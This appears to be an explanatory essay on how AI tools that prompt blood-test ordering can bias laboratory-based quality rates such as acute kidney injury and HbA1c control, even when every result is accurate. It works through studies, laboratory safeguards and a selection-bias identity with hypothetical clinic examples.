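# Laboratory results as evidence about AI tools that influence test ordering

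## How a blood test becomes a quality figure

A laboratory measure is a figure that a hospital or insurer calculates from many patients' test results, such as the share of people with diabetes whose blood glucose is poorly controlled, or the share of inpatients who develop acute kidney injury (AKI). AKI is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors usually recognise from a rise in blood creatinine between tests. Hospitals and insurers use these figures to compare clinics and to decide whether a change in care has worked. Sometimes the change is an artificial intelligence (AI) tool, such as software that scans patient records and flags people at risk. The tool may well change which patients have blood taken and how often, even though laboratory measures look like an especially fair test of it because it cannot change what the laboratory's machines report.

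A hospital might install such a tool to protect patients' kidneys. The tool flags patients on drugs that can harm the kidneys, staff order more creatinine tests for them, and a year later the hospital's rate of acute kidney injury (AKI) has gone up. Although every creatinine value in the record is correct, the rate alone cannot show whether the new way of working harmed patients or the extra tests found injuries that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

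Something similar happened at a children's hospital in North Carolina, with simpler software that didn't use AI. *Impact of a Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Medication-induced Kidney Injury* (Stoudemire, Akil and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily report, drawn from the electronic health record, of children receiving drugs that can damage the kidneys. Pharmacists reviewed the list, suggested safer drugs, prepared daily creatinine orders and reminded staff about fluids. Creatinine tests rose from 770.8 to 1,013.6 per 1,000 days of exposure to the drugs. The team had hoped to cut the share of exposed children who developed acute kidney injury (AKI) by a quarter, but it rose from 23.0% to 38.2%.

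The team thinks better detection may explain part of the rise, but it also offers other explanations. Doctors had stopped the drugs in children who could do without them, so those still exposed were probably sicker, and the project later added intensive care and bone marrow transplant patients. Two findings count against detection as the only explanation. Extra testing should find mostly mild cases, but the mix of mild and severe AKI did not change significantly. The Cincinnati programme that the hospital was copying had also increased creatinine monitoring, yet AKI among its exposed patients fell from 25.5% to 14.5%.

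The rate of exposure fell by 42%, from 11.3 to 6.6 children per 1,000 patient-days. Multiplying this rate by the AKI share gives about 2.6 detected cases per 1,000 patient-days before and 2.5 after, though the averages may not cover exactly the same months. A reader could therefore use the same creatinine results to report that kidney injury among exposed children rose by two thirds or that the number of cases per 1,000 patient-days hardly changed.

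### From the order to the measure

Laboratory specialists have long insisted that a test involves more than the analyser. Plebani (2019), in *Total testing process*, traces the idea to George Lundberg's 1981 description of the "brain-to-brain loop", which runs from a clinician's question to the action taken on the answer. Plebani stresses that the first steps usually happen outside the laboratory and are partly beyond its staff's control. Overmars, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues (2022), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, draw on years of reusing laboratory data at a Dutch university hospital and divide the process into ordering, preanalysis, analysis and postanalysis. A quality figure needs one more step at the end. A single creatinine test can illustrate the whole sequence.

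A blood test starts with a decision to order it. A doctor may be worried about an antibiotic, a ward protocol may call for creatinine every morning, or software may present an order for someone to sign. Test ordering means all such decisions about who is tested, for what, when and how often. A radiology request usually includes the clinical question ("pneumonia?"), but a laboratory order form, as Overmars and colleagues point out, usually does not, so the record often lacks the reason for the test. The absence of a test is also informative. If nobody ordered a C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, the patient probably had no fever and the value would most likely have been normal.

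These decisions are far from random. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first, healthiest class. Wards collect routine samples early in the morning, so a test at an odd hour often means that somebody was worried. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* cites evidence that the hour of an order predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. Local habit also affects testing. In *National variation in acute kidney injury diagnosis and monitoring*, a survey of 1,896 adult intensive care units in China, 70.7% of units reported measuring creatinine at least daily as a routine.

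Next, somebody draws the blood. The type of tube and the delay before analysis can both affect a result. Blood cells go on consuming glucose after the draw, so a glucose sample left standing will read low. An analyser then measures the creatinine. No method is perfectly repeatable, and the *AACC Guidance Document on Laboratory Investigation of Acute Kidney Injury* by El-Khoury, Hoenig and colleagues (2021) advises against routine use of any creatinine method whose results vary by more than 3.4% within one laboratory. A change in calibration can also shift all later results. The Utrecht laboratory where Overmars and colleagues work recalibrated its creatinine test in 2013, and average values were lower in the years that followed.

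The laboratory information system is the software that connects the analysers to the patient record. It flags unusual values and calculates others from the measurements, such as an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. It releases a result once a specialist has approved it or it has passed a preset protocol. The patient record stores the number, sometimes without the technical details, which may remain in the laboratory's system.

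Months later, an analyst runs a query that selects the patients who belong in the measure, picks which of their results to use and compares those results with a threshold. The query must also handle patients who have no result, and how it does so can affect the quality figure as much as anything that happened in the laboratory. Certification and quality control cover the middle of this process, whereas an AI tool that prompts orders acts at the beginning.

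### Glucose and kidney tests

HbA1c, or glycated haemoglobin, is a blood measure of average glucose over roughly the past three months, which laboratories commonly report as a percentage. Many adults with diabetes aim for less than 7%. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which sets measures for American health plans, uses two other thresholds. Its *Glycemic Status Assessment for Patients With Diabetes (GSD)* gives the percentage of people aged 18 to 75 with diabetes whose most recent reading is below 8%, and the percentage whose most recent reading is above 9%. An estimate from a continuous glucose monitor can be used in place of HbA1c. Each patient is classified by a single reading, so the date of the last test matters as well as its result.

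Creatinine is a waste product, largely from muscle, that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. It builds up when the kidneys fail, but only after a delay, which the review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* puts at 24 to 48 hours after filtration falls. This delay is one reason developers have built AI models to predict acute kidney injury (AKI) in advance. A single value is also hard to interpret because people differ in their usual level, so the standard definition of AKI is based on a change in creatinine.

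That definition comes from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), a nonprofit foundation that writes clinical guidelines. As Kellum and Lameire (2013), in *Diagnosis, evaluation, and management of acute kidney injury*, set it out, a patient has AKI if any one of these holds:

- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours;
- creatinine rises to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline, and the rise is known or presumed to have happened within the past seven days;
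- urine output stays below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours.

A draft revision that KDIGO (2026) released for comment would add structural abnormalities of the kidney to the criteria, but the studies discussed here use the older creatinine rules.

The time windows make the definition sensitive to when tests are ordered. Suppose a patient's creatinine is 0.9 mg/dL on Monday and 1.2 on Tuesday. The rise is 0.3 within 48 hours, so the patient has AKI. Now suppose nobody orders a test until Friday, when the result is also 1.2. The 48-hour window has closed, 1.2 is only 1.33 times the baseline, and on these creatinine values the patient does not have AKI. The two versions differ only in ascertainment, the finding of cases, since the patient's kidneys and the laboratory's accuracy are the same in both.

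KDIGO sets no universal schedule for creatinine tests. Kellum and Lameire leave the interval to clinical judgment, with the general rule that high-risk inpatients should be tested at least daily. In practice, testing can be much less frequent. *Effects of inpatient creatinine testing frequency on acute kidney injury identification* (Oliveira, Duarte-Ramos and colleagues, 2024) found a gap of more than 48 hours between creatinine tests in nearly half of the stays it analysed at a Portuguese hospital. In 370 stays, creatinine rose far enough to suggest AKI, but the tests did not satisfy KDIGO's time limits. Some of those rises may have been too slow to count as acute, but nobody can tell without tests in between.

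### The parts of a rate

Any such measure is a fraction. The numerator is the number of events, here stays with AKI. The denominator is the total number of patients, stays or days that the measure covers. Exclusions are rules that remove cases before the fraction is calculated.

The Portuguese figures show how much depends on the last of these. The hospital had 33,539 adult stays. Oliveira and colleagues excluded 13,061 because they had no creatinine test and 3,220 because creatinine was already high at admission, which left 17,269 (the published figure, 11 more than the subtraction gives). They found AKI by the KDIGO criteria in 1,572 of these, or 9.1%.

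That is a tested-only rate, computed only among patients who have a result. Including the 13,061 untested stays in the denominator, and assuming none of them involved AKI, lowers the rate to 5.2%. That figure is surely too low, because some injuries go unnoticed. But it is hard to believe that untested patients had AKI as often as tested ones, because their doctors saw no reason to check. The true rate for all these stays probably lies between the two, but it can't be determined from the creatinine results.

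The exclusion was reasonable for studying how testing gaps affect diagnosis, but it can mislead a reader who takes 9.1% as the rate among everyone admitted. In *Risk Factors and Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Urology Patients*, only 196 of the 530 adults admitted to the ward met the inclusion criteria and had the two creatinine tests needed to detect a change. Clinicians had tested mainly patients they thought were at risk, so the paper limits its incidence figures to the monitored group.

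### Why laboratory results look like a fair judge

The main reason to judge an AI tool by laboratory results, despite these problems, is that the alternatives are often worse. Overmars and colleagues note that laboratory data are plentiful, mostly numeric, stored in a structured way and produced by certified laboratories. Laboratory results have a further advantage for evaluating AI, because much of the rest of the record is text or coding that the tool itself may help to produce.

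If a tool drafts notes or suggests diagnosis codes, the number of recorded diagnoses of acute kidney injury (AKI) can change because the wording changed. Even a simple alert can have this effect. *Utilizing electronic medical records alert to improve documentation* describes an alert designed to get doctors to record AKI in newborns. The number of written diagnoses would therefore have been a poor guide to the babies' kidney health. Creatinine provided a separate check. By the KDIGO creatinine criteria, 57 of 883 newborns (6.5%) had AKI before the alert and 148 of 2,000 (7.4%) had it after.

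Risk scores are even more awkward to use as outcomes. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a machine-learning tool in Chicago that estimates a patient's risk of acute kidney injury (AKI) from laboratory results and vital signs and writes the score into the patient's record. Judging the tool by whether scores fell would have meant judging it by its own output, so the researchers used the peak change in creatinine over seven days instead. Among 180 high-risk patients, an early visit from a kidney specialist made no significant difference to this measure. AKI developed in 42% of those assigned the visit and 36% of the others, which was also not a significant difference. The creatinine measure is useful because it can show a lack of benefit. However, the peak is only the highest value among the tests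 staff happened to run, so even this outcome depends partly on testing.

Creatinine and HbA1c are attractive here because they have value integrity, meaning that the reported result is what the analyser measured in the specimen, unaltered. But value integrity applies only to individual results. A hospital judging a tool needs a rate, which can mislead even when every result behind it is unaltered.

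1. The AI tool cannot change laboratory results.
2. The tool changes which patients have tests, and when.
3. The hospital computes its measure from the patients who have results.
4. Therefore the measure can move while patients' health stays the same.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. The first premise is included because it is the reason people trust the figure. It has exceptions, and the third premise needs adjusting for official measures that count an untested patient as a bad outcome. The conclusion is only that the measure *can* move in this way, and it leaves open how far and in which direction. Ordering-driven bias here means the part of a measured rate, or of a change in it, that comes from who had tests and when, not from patients' health. In North Carolina, that part could be most of the rise or very little of it.

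The next sections test these steps, beginning with what value integrity protects. They then cover the arithmetic of selective testing, which links the third premise to the conclusion, and the evidence for the second premise, that AI tools change test ordering. Kidney injury and glucose control are the worked cases, and the remedies follow.

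## What is protected when an AI tool cannot alter results

The first premise, that an AI tool cannot change laboratory results, is a claim about value integrity, meaning that the reported number is the one the analyser produced from the specimen. The analyser could still be wrong, or the blood could have come from the wrong patient. Laboratories use some safeguards against bad measurement and others against later alteration, and a hospital that trusts its results relies on both.

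### How laboratories protect a value

Calibration adjusts an analyser using materials of known concentration. *Analytic Systems*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires laboratories to verify calibration at least every six months for all but the simplest tests, using a low, a middle and a high value. These checks catch an analyser that reads consistently too high, or one that is accurate at normal creatinine levels but not at very high ones.

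Problems can arise within six months, so laboratories also run quality control samples. For a numerical test, staff must run two control materials of different concentrations each day they test patients, and they may not report patients' results until the controls are within limits. The controls should reveal errors caused by spoiled reagents, a hot room or a careless operator. If a control fails, the laboratory must also review the patient results it has produced since the controls last passed.

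Proficiency testing adds an outside check to the laboratory's own. An external programme sends samples and grades the laboratory's results. The eCFR rules for routine chemistry require at least five samples, three times a year. Staff must test them with the ordinary workload, as many times as they would test a patient's specimen, and may not discuss the results with other laboratories before the reporting deadline. A laboratory that deliberately sends its samples elsewhere for testing can lose its certificate for at least a year. These rules are meant to prevent special treatment and copying, and the grading can reveal consistent errors that a laboratory has not noticed.

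The pass limits are fairly loose. A creatinine result passes if it is within 10% or 0.2 mg/dL of the target, whichever is greater, and an HbA1c result passes if it is within 8%. HbA1c came under these federal limits only in January 2025, and Genzen, a pathologist, notes that the 8% figure was controversial. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) also grades some of the laboratories it accredits against a 6% limit. A laboratory that reports 9.1% for a sample with a target of 8.5% passes at 8% but fails at 6%, and the same error in a patient's result would wrongly put the patient above the 9% threshold.

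A steady error matters less for AKI, which depends on a change between two results. If an analyser reads creatinine 0.1 mg/dL too high on both days, the measured rise in mg/dL is still correct. HbA1c is compared with a fixed threshold, so a steady error changes how many patients reach it. In both cases, the analyser makes the same error whether or not an AI tool flagged the patient. Such errors can distort comparisons between hospitals, or between years if the laboratory changes its method, even though the tool did not cause them.

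Altering results is a separate problem. Many laboratories seek accreditation to ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories. NATA, the Australian accreditation body, explains in its *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023) that a laboratory must protect its records from unauthorised changes. When someone amends a record, the laboratory must keep both versions, with the date and the person responsible. American laboratories must also keep the original report with any corrected one. Somebody with the right permissions could still change a creatinine value, but there should be a record of the change.

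The most direct way to stop an AI tool from altering results is to give it no write access to the laboratory information system, so that it can read results but cannot add, edit or delete them. Whether the tool has write access depends on how the hospital has set up its software, so an evaluator should check. The patient record also holds a copy of each result, and a tool that can write to the record might be able to change that copy even if the laboratory's version is safe. Comparing a sample of results from the two systems would show whether they match.

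None of these safeguards covers which patients are tested. An American laboratory needs a request from an authorised person that gives the patient's identity, the test and the date of collection, but it does not have to check whether the clinic is testing the right people. It could pass every inspection even if the clinic sent blood only from the healthiest half of its patients.

Test ordering can even interfere with one form of quality control. Some laboratories track a running average of patients' results because a sudden drift may mean that an analyser is faulty. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns that changes in test ordering can shift these averages too. An AI tool that sent many more high-risk patients for creatinine tests could therefore set off an alarm even though the analyser was working properly. Control materials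 avoid this problem because they do not come from the hospital's current patients.

### Software that releases or holds results

In many laboratories, software determines which results go straight to the patient record and which wait for a person. Titus (2022) describes the system at Mayo Clinic's central laboratory, which tests about 8,000 specimens a day. The software applies the laboratory's rules to each raw result, checking whether the controls passed, whether the analyser raised an error and whether the value is plausible. Burst red cells can make potassium read falsely high, so if a specimen has too many of them, the software holds the potassium result and releases the others from the same panel. The laboratory then asks for a new specimen.

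This process doesn't change any numbers, but a result can go missing, at least until somebody draws more blood. The rejection rules affect how many go missing. Mayo was rejecting 8.1% of its tests for AST, a liver enzyme, until a better threshold for burst cells reduced that to 1.5%.

Release software can also fail. A new analyser at Mayo sent a different message about burst cells, which the software did not recognise, so for three tests it did not hold results that it should have held. The reported values were still what the analyser had measured, but the check on the specimen had failed, so value integrity in the strict sense guarantees little.

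Machine-learning versions do the same job with more flexible rules. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, used 63,201 blood counts from a Thai hospital to train and test models that separate acceptable results from those needing review, without editing any of them. At one setting, the best model caught 95.0% of the results that needed review and passed 81.5% of the acceptable ones, compared with 89.0% and 45.5% for the hospital's existing rules.

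The study's counts imply that about 57% of specimens from hospital wards needed review, compared with 21% of the rest. Most results held for review presumably reach the record after a person has looked at them, but the sicker patients wait longer. Results that show kidney injury may be delayed in a similar way. Many laboratories use a delta check, which compares a result with the patient's previous one and holds the new one if the change is suspiciously large. A creatinine that has doubled since yesterday may mean that somebody mixed up two specimens, or it may be a case that an AKI measure is meant to count. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* points out that delta checks cannot work for new patients, who have no earlier result.

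Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić note in *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results* that laboratories accredited to the 2022 standard must validate the automatic release of results and assess its risks to patients. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* call for checking every rule and releasing no patients' results during the check. If a later version of a learning system trains on decisions that an earlier version influenced, its apparent accuracy may partly reflect agreement with the earlier version. The review of AI in clinical chemistry suggests evaluating the later version on separate data that people have reviewed.

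The first premise still holds when results are released automatically, provided that the laboratory controls the release software and the clinical AI tool has no influence on it. A product that both prompted the orders and decided which results to release would select the evidence about itself at both steps, even if every released number were genuine.

### Reflex tests and calculated values

A reflex test is one that the laboratory runs automatically because of an earlier result. In an example from Overmars and colleagues, the laboratory measures free T4, a thyroid hormone, only when a first thyroid test called TSH is outside its normal range. The free T4 value is as trustworthy as any other result. The patients who have one are highly selected, but the selection rule is written down, so an analyst can reasonably assume that a patient with a normal TSH and no free T4 result would have had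 a normal free T4. An AI tool that prompts TSH tests will also indirectly increase the number of free T4 tests.

The premise is harder to apply to calculated values. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the usual figure for how well the kidneys filter blood, is calculated from creatinine and facts such as age and sex rather than measured by an analyser. In 2013 the Utrecht laboratory replaced the MDRD equation with the newer CKD-EPI equation, and Overmars and colleagues report that the distribution of its eGFR values changed significantly.

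A 50-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL has an eGFR of about 59 by the MDRD equation and about 66 by the 2009 CKD-EPI equation. These figures leave out the race adjustment that both equations originally contained. Doctors commonly treat a value below 60 as a sign of reduced kidney function, so switching from MDRD to CKD-EPI could move her above that threshold on the same blood sample.

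The premise therefore holds for creatinine, but it holds for eGFR only if the equation stays fixed and the AI tool does not do the calculation. If either condition fails, an analyst with the creatinine values can, in principle, simply recompute every eGFR with one equation. Overmars and colleagues make a sensible exception for studies of how doctors made decisions, where the analyst should keep the original figures because the doctors saw those.

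### Results from outside the main laboratory

The glucose management indicator (GMI), an estimate from a wearable glucose sensor, can replace HbA1c in the quality measures. The usual formula is 3.31 plus 0.02392 times the sensor's average glucose in mg/dL. An average of 235 gives a GMI of 8.93%, and an average of 240 gives 9.05%, so a sensor that reads about 2% high can raise a patient's GMI from below the 9% threshold to above it.

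The premise as stated does not hold for the GMI, because nobody sends a specimen to an analyser and the federal proficiency limits for glucose exclude devices cleared for home use. The GMI may still be a good estimate, but a hospital has to establish that separately. The hospital should also ask who makes the software. If the same company makes the AI tool that advises patients on insulin and the program that calculates their GMI, the GMI is no longer independent of the tool.

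Bedside meters fall somewhere in between. The 2022 edition of ISO 15189 requires laboratories to appoint someone responsible for the quality of bedside testing and someone to manage staff training, although NATA notes that the standard excludes patients' self-testing. In the United States, many simple devices are classed as waived tests, for which the minimum requirement is to follow the manufacturer's directions, according to the laboratory-quality site Westgard. A meter that transmits its own readings to the record under the laboratory's supervision comes close to satisfying the premise. If a nurse types the reading in, the premise depends on accurate typing, and if an AI charting assistant enters it, the tool is writing the result.

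Imported results vary in how well they are protected from alteration. An American laboratory that refers a specimen to another laboratory may not revise the result it receives and must be able to produce an exact duplicate of the report. This preserves the result's integrity, though Overmars and colleagues caution that two laboratories can get substantially different values from the same sample. Results from patients' home tests are less secure because, as the same paper notes, they bypass the laboratory's auditable approval and release.

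ONC's *eCQM 122 Diabetes*, an official answer about the US government's version of the 9% measure, shows how such results can enter a rate. The question came from a practice that tracked HbA1c for patients with eye complications but did not order the tests. It usually got the figures from other doctors' reports, the patients or their devices. According to the answer, a patient-reported test can count if the results go to a laboratory or provider's office for analysis. The practice must also have the result and its date in structured fields of the record. An AI tool could fill in those fields from scanned letters. A hospital that used such a tool could no longer say that the tool was unable to alter results, even if every laboratory involved did its work properly.

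### A correct value from the wrong moment

Some values pass every safeguard and still mislead. Overmars and colleagues give the example of a badly injured patient who has lost a great deal of blood but has normal haemoglobin. The measurement is correct and most likely reflects successful transfusions. Creatinine lags behind kidney failure, so a specimen drawn one hour after the injury will usually give a reassuring result, which calibration cannot correct.

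In these cases, the premise that the AI tool cannot alter results is fully true. The problem is the timing of the tests, which is part of test ordering. It therefore helps to distinguish two ways in which laboratory evidence can be independent of an AI tool.

Values are independent of the tool if it has no influence on the numbers after the blood is drawn. Selection is independent if the tool has no influence on who is tested or when. Either kind of independence can exist without the other. A tool that copies outside results into the record but plays no part in ordering may threaten only the values, while a tool that prompts creatinine orders but has no write access affects only the selection.

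Laboratory evidence about an AI tool that affects test ordering is partly independent of the tool. The tool cannot alter a test's result, but it can influence which patients are tested, and therefore the rates calculated from the results. Similarly, if a school chooses which pupils sit an externally marked exam, the average may overstate how well its pupils perform even though each mark is accurate.

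A hospital that does not know how far the tool shaped the selection cannot know how far to trust the rate. Partly independent evidence still has value, because this problem does not apply to everything else the results can establish.

Suppose a patient's creatinine was 0.9 mg/dL on Monday and 1.8 on Thursday. It has doubled, whatever the reason for the second test. Measurement noise is not a plausible explanation, because even at the 3.4% limit on imprecision for routine creatinine methods, two measurements of an unchanged level would differ by more than about 10% only one time in twenty. The blood could have been mislabelled, but a repeat test would normally expose that. A doctor can act on this result, and a safety reviewer can investigate what happened to the patient between Monday and Thursday.

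Counts of such patients also give a minimum. If 40 patients had a confirmed doubling, at least 40 had one, however the hospital chose whom to test, and more testing could only have found others. The minimum is less reliable for small changes. In a patient whose creatinine is stable at 3.0 mg/dL, noise at the same 3.4% would produce an apparent rise of 0.3 mg/dL in roughly one pair of tests in fifty, so heavy testing can create a few false cases of AKI as well as find real ones.

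A single result can also refute a claim about every patient. If a vendor says that none of the patients its software manages has an HbA1c above 9%, one valid result of 10% from that group would disprove this. However, even a thousand results below 9% would not prove the claim if the software had influenced who was tested.

Value independence also leaves fewer explanations to check when a rate changes. If a hospital has confirmed that its creatinine values are intact and its methods unchanged, it can set aside altered values and look for changes in patients' health, the mix of patients and testing. Testing leaves dated records that an analyst can count.

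## How accurate results give a biased rate when testing is selective

Counting tests can show that a clinic's testing has changed, but not how much the change has shifted a rate calculated from the results. The size of the shift depends on which patients are now tested more and which are tested less. A small hypothetical clinic can illustrate this.

The clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes. Its records mark 400 of them as high-risk, and 35% of this group have an HbA1c above 9%. The other 600 are low-risk, and 10% of them are above 9%. That makes 140 high-risk and 60 low-risk patients above 9%, so the true rate of poor control is 20%. The clinic's laboratory is perfectly accurate, but the clinic doesn't know this rate because it has never tested every patient.

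At first, doctors test 70% of each group and the tested-only rate is correct. Then the clinic installs one of two AI tools. Tool A prompts doctors to order HbA1c for patients it predicts will have high readings, and doctors skip some routine tests for other patients. Tool B sends reminders through a phone app, and most low-risk patients respond to them while most high-risk patients ignore them. In every case, the patients who have a test are typical of their own risk group.

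| Testing pattern | High-risk patients tested | Low-risk patients tested | Above 9% among the tested | Tested-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of each group | 280 of 400 | 420 of 600 | 140 of 700 | 20.0% |
| Tool A | 360 of 400 | 300 of 600 | 156 of 660 | 23.6% |
| Tool B | 200 of 400 | 540 of 600 | 124 of 740 | 16.8% |

Everyone's health is the same in every row, but a manager comparing the two tools would still see a gap of almost seven percentage points in favour of Tool B, all of it due to ordering-driven bias. The direction of the bias is hard to predict from the total number of tests. Tool A raised the rate with fewer tests than before, while Tool B lowered it with more tests.

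### The size of the error

The general rule behind these figures comes from survey statistics. Meng (2018) derives it in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* as a variation on an identity that Hartley and Ross published in 1954.

Give each patient two numbers. Y is 1 if the patient's HbA1c is above 9% and 0 if it is not, whether or not anyone has measured it. R is 1 if the patient has a test and 0 if not. The mean of Y over all 1,000 patients is the true rate, and the mean of R is the share tested. The product RY is 1 only for patients who are above 9% and also have a test, so:

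tested-only rate = mean(RY) ÷ mean(R)

Subtracting the true rate, mean(Y), from both sides gives the error:

tested-only rate − true rate = (mean(RY) − mean(R) × mean(Y)) ÷ mean(R)

The expression in the outer brackets is the covariance of Y and R, a standard measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The error in a tested-only rate is therefore the covariance of outcome and testing divided by the share tested.

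For Tool A, mean(RY) is 0.156, mean(R) is 0.66 and mean(Y) is 0.20. The covariance is 0.156 − (0.66 × 0.20) = 0.024. Dividing this by 0.66 gives 0.036, so the rate is 3.6 points too high. For Tool B, the covariance is −0.024 and the rate is 3.2 points too low. The error is slightly smaller because Tool B tests more patients.

Tool A leads to tests for 156 of the 200 poorly controlled patients (78%) and for 504 of the other 800 (63%). When the outcome is yes or no, the covariance is the difference between these two testing rates multiplied by the true rate of the outcome and by the share of patients without it: 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.024. If the two groups were tested equally often, the covariance and the error would both be zero, however few patients were tested.

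Meng emphasises that the identity is exact. It is only algebra, so it holds whether a doctor, a lottery or software chose the patients. It does require trustworthy recorded values, which the laboratory's safeguards are meant to provide. Value integrity therefore removes one source of error but does not affect the covariance.

More data may not help either. The usual 95% confidence interval for Tool A's 156 out of 660 runs from about 20.4% to 26.9%, which just excludes the true rate. Pooling results from ten identical clinics would narrow the interval to about 22.6% to 24.7%, which still excludes the true rate because the calculation allows for chance but not for selection. A random sample of about 110 of the clinic's 1,000 patients would typically come as close to the true rate as Tool A's 660 results do.

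The loss can be far worse in large populations. Meng estimated a correlation of only −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large 2016 election survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400. Dempsey (2020), in *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts*, applied the same reasoning to coronavirus testing in Indiana. If infected people were 1.5 times as likely as others to get a test, then testing 0.3% of the state, about 20,000 people, would give an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of 168. Part of that loss comes from errors in the tests.

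Nobody can calculate the covariance from the tested patients alone, because it depends on the outcomes of the untested ones. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes this point about surveys, where researchers have data only on the people who answered. The error in our example is known only because the clinic is invented. Tool A's 660 results would be the same whether the other 340 patients were all above 9% or all below it.

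### A change in health and a change in selection

Hospitals usually judge a tool by comparing a rate before and after its introduction. Each measured rate is the true rate plus an error, so the measured change has two parts:

measured change = change in the true rate + change in the error

The first part is the change in patients' health. The second part is the ordering-driven bias in the comparison, and it comes from selection. When the clinic moves from even testing to Tool A, the first part is zero and the second is 3.6 points.

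The two parts can also go in opposite directions. Suppose Tool A helps, and the share of high-risk patients above 9% falls from 35% to 30%. The clinic then has 180 poorly controlled patients instead of 200, and the true rate falls from 20% to 18%. With Tool A's pattern of testing, the clinic finds 138 of them among the 660 patients tested, or 20.9%. Tool A therefore appears to have made things slightly worse, although it brought 20 patients under control. Tool B could appear to help while doing harm. If the share of high-risk patients above 9% rose to 40%, the true rate would rise to 22%, but the clinic would report 134 of 740, or 18.1%.

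The error from selective testing depends partly on patients' health. Tool A's error was 3.6 points when nobody's health had changed and is 2.9 points after the improvement, because the two risk groups have become more alike, so testing one more than the other distorts the rate less. An analyst who calculated the error once and subtracted it every year would get less accurate estimates as patients' health changed.

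Comparing biased rates over time does not necessarily remove the bias, because the error can change between measurements. Dempsey examined this for coronavirus, where some scientists argued that daily counts could still show a trend because they missed a constant share of infections. He found that the errors can cancel when selection, the share tested, measurement error and prevalence all stay constant, but if prevalence is constant, there is no trend to find.

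In the clinic, the hope is partly justified. If Tool A's pattern of testing had been in place both before and after the improvement, the measured rate would have fallen from 23.6% to 20.9%. This fall of 2.7 points exaggerates the true fall of 2.0 points but is in the right direction. Comparing two years in which testing was stable is therefore much safer than comparing the year before a tool arrived with the year after, when testing is most likely to have changed.

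### Visits, tests and other sources of error

A laboratory result requires a patient to have a visit and a clinician to order the test. Yang, Shi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects*, treat these as separate stages. Informative presence is the bias that arises when a patient's health affects whether and how often the patient visits. Informative observation is the bias that arises when health affects whether a clinician orders the test at that visit. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Presence and Observation*, apply both terms more loosely to the type, timing and frequency of data collection.

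Attendance and test ordering both contribute to the same covariance. Under Tool A, 300 of the 600 low-risk patients have a test. Perhaps only 300 came to the clinic and all had blood taken, or all 600 came and doctors ordered the test for half. The rate is 23.6% either way. A manager who wanted to change the rate would need to know which had happened, since reminding patients to attend would do little if they were already coming.

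Cocoros, Ochoa and colleagues (2019), in *Denominators Matter*, give a real example of the first stage. They calculated the obesity rate among adults at three groups of practices in Massachusetts, changing only the visits required for a patient to be counted. The rate was 24.1% among patients with at least one visit in two years, 26.3% among those with at least one in the past year, and 28.5% among those with at least two. A state telephone survey gave 23.6%, although it relied on self-reports. The smoking rate stayed between 15.4% and 15.8% under every rule, so a stricter rule about visits does not distort every measure.

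Even more selection can occur at the second stage. Yang and colleagues looked at outpatient visits in All of Us, a large American research programme. The median patient with at least one glucose result had glucose measured at only 9.1% of visits. They also caution that sicker patients don't always have more data, because poor access to care can keep some of the sickest away.

Their most useful finding for an evaluator, from comparing 20 existing methods on simulated data, is that correcting for visits but not for the decision to test could produce more bias than correcting for neither. Methods that correct only for visits assume that every visit produces a measurement, so they attribute to visits a distortion that comes from test ordering.

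Selective testing can lead to a mistake about whether patients' health changed, while confounding can lead to a mistake about why it changed. Suppose the clinic tested all 1,000 patients every year, and the rate fell from 20% to 18% in the year it installed a tool. The fall would be real, but if doctors had also started prescribing a better drug that year, the drug might have caused it. An evaluation can have both problems, and testing everybody would fix only the one caused by selective testing.

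Measurement error makes individual results wrong. Dempsey shows that its effect interacts with that of selection, rather than simply adding to it. Together they can enlarge the error in a rate, shrink it or reverse its direction. Suppose the clinic's analyser began to read slightly low and missed 26 of the 156 high readings under Tool A. The reported rate would be 130 of 660, or 19.7%, which is almost exactly right. Repairing the analyser would then make the individual results more accurate but the rate less accurate.

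### Why a result is missing

Whether an analyst can correct for selective testing depends on why results are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations, and their names are easy to misread.

Results are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with the patients. For example, a courier might lose a box containing a random mixture of the clinic's specimens. The remaining results would still represent everyone, apart from chance differences.

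Results are missing at random if their absence depends only on information in the records. This can be true even when testing rates differ between groups, as with Tool A, which leads to tests for 90% of one group and 50% of the other. The tested patients are typical of their group, so the results correctly show that 35% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group are above 9%. The bias arises only when the clinic pools the two groups' results, and an analyst who knows each patient's group can correct it.

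Results are missing not at random if their absence still depends on the missing value after allowing for everything in the records. Suppose the clinic has no AI tool and its doctors test 70% of each risk group, but they choose patients who look unwell and don't record why. They might find 112 of the 140 poorly controlled patients in the high-risk group and 48 of the 60 in the low-risk group. The rate among tested patients would then be 160 of 700, or 22.9%, compared with a true rate of 20%. The records would show an analyst that both groups were tested equally, so the analyst would find nothing to correct.

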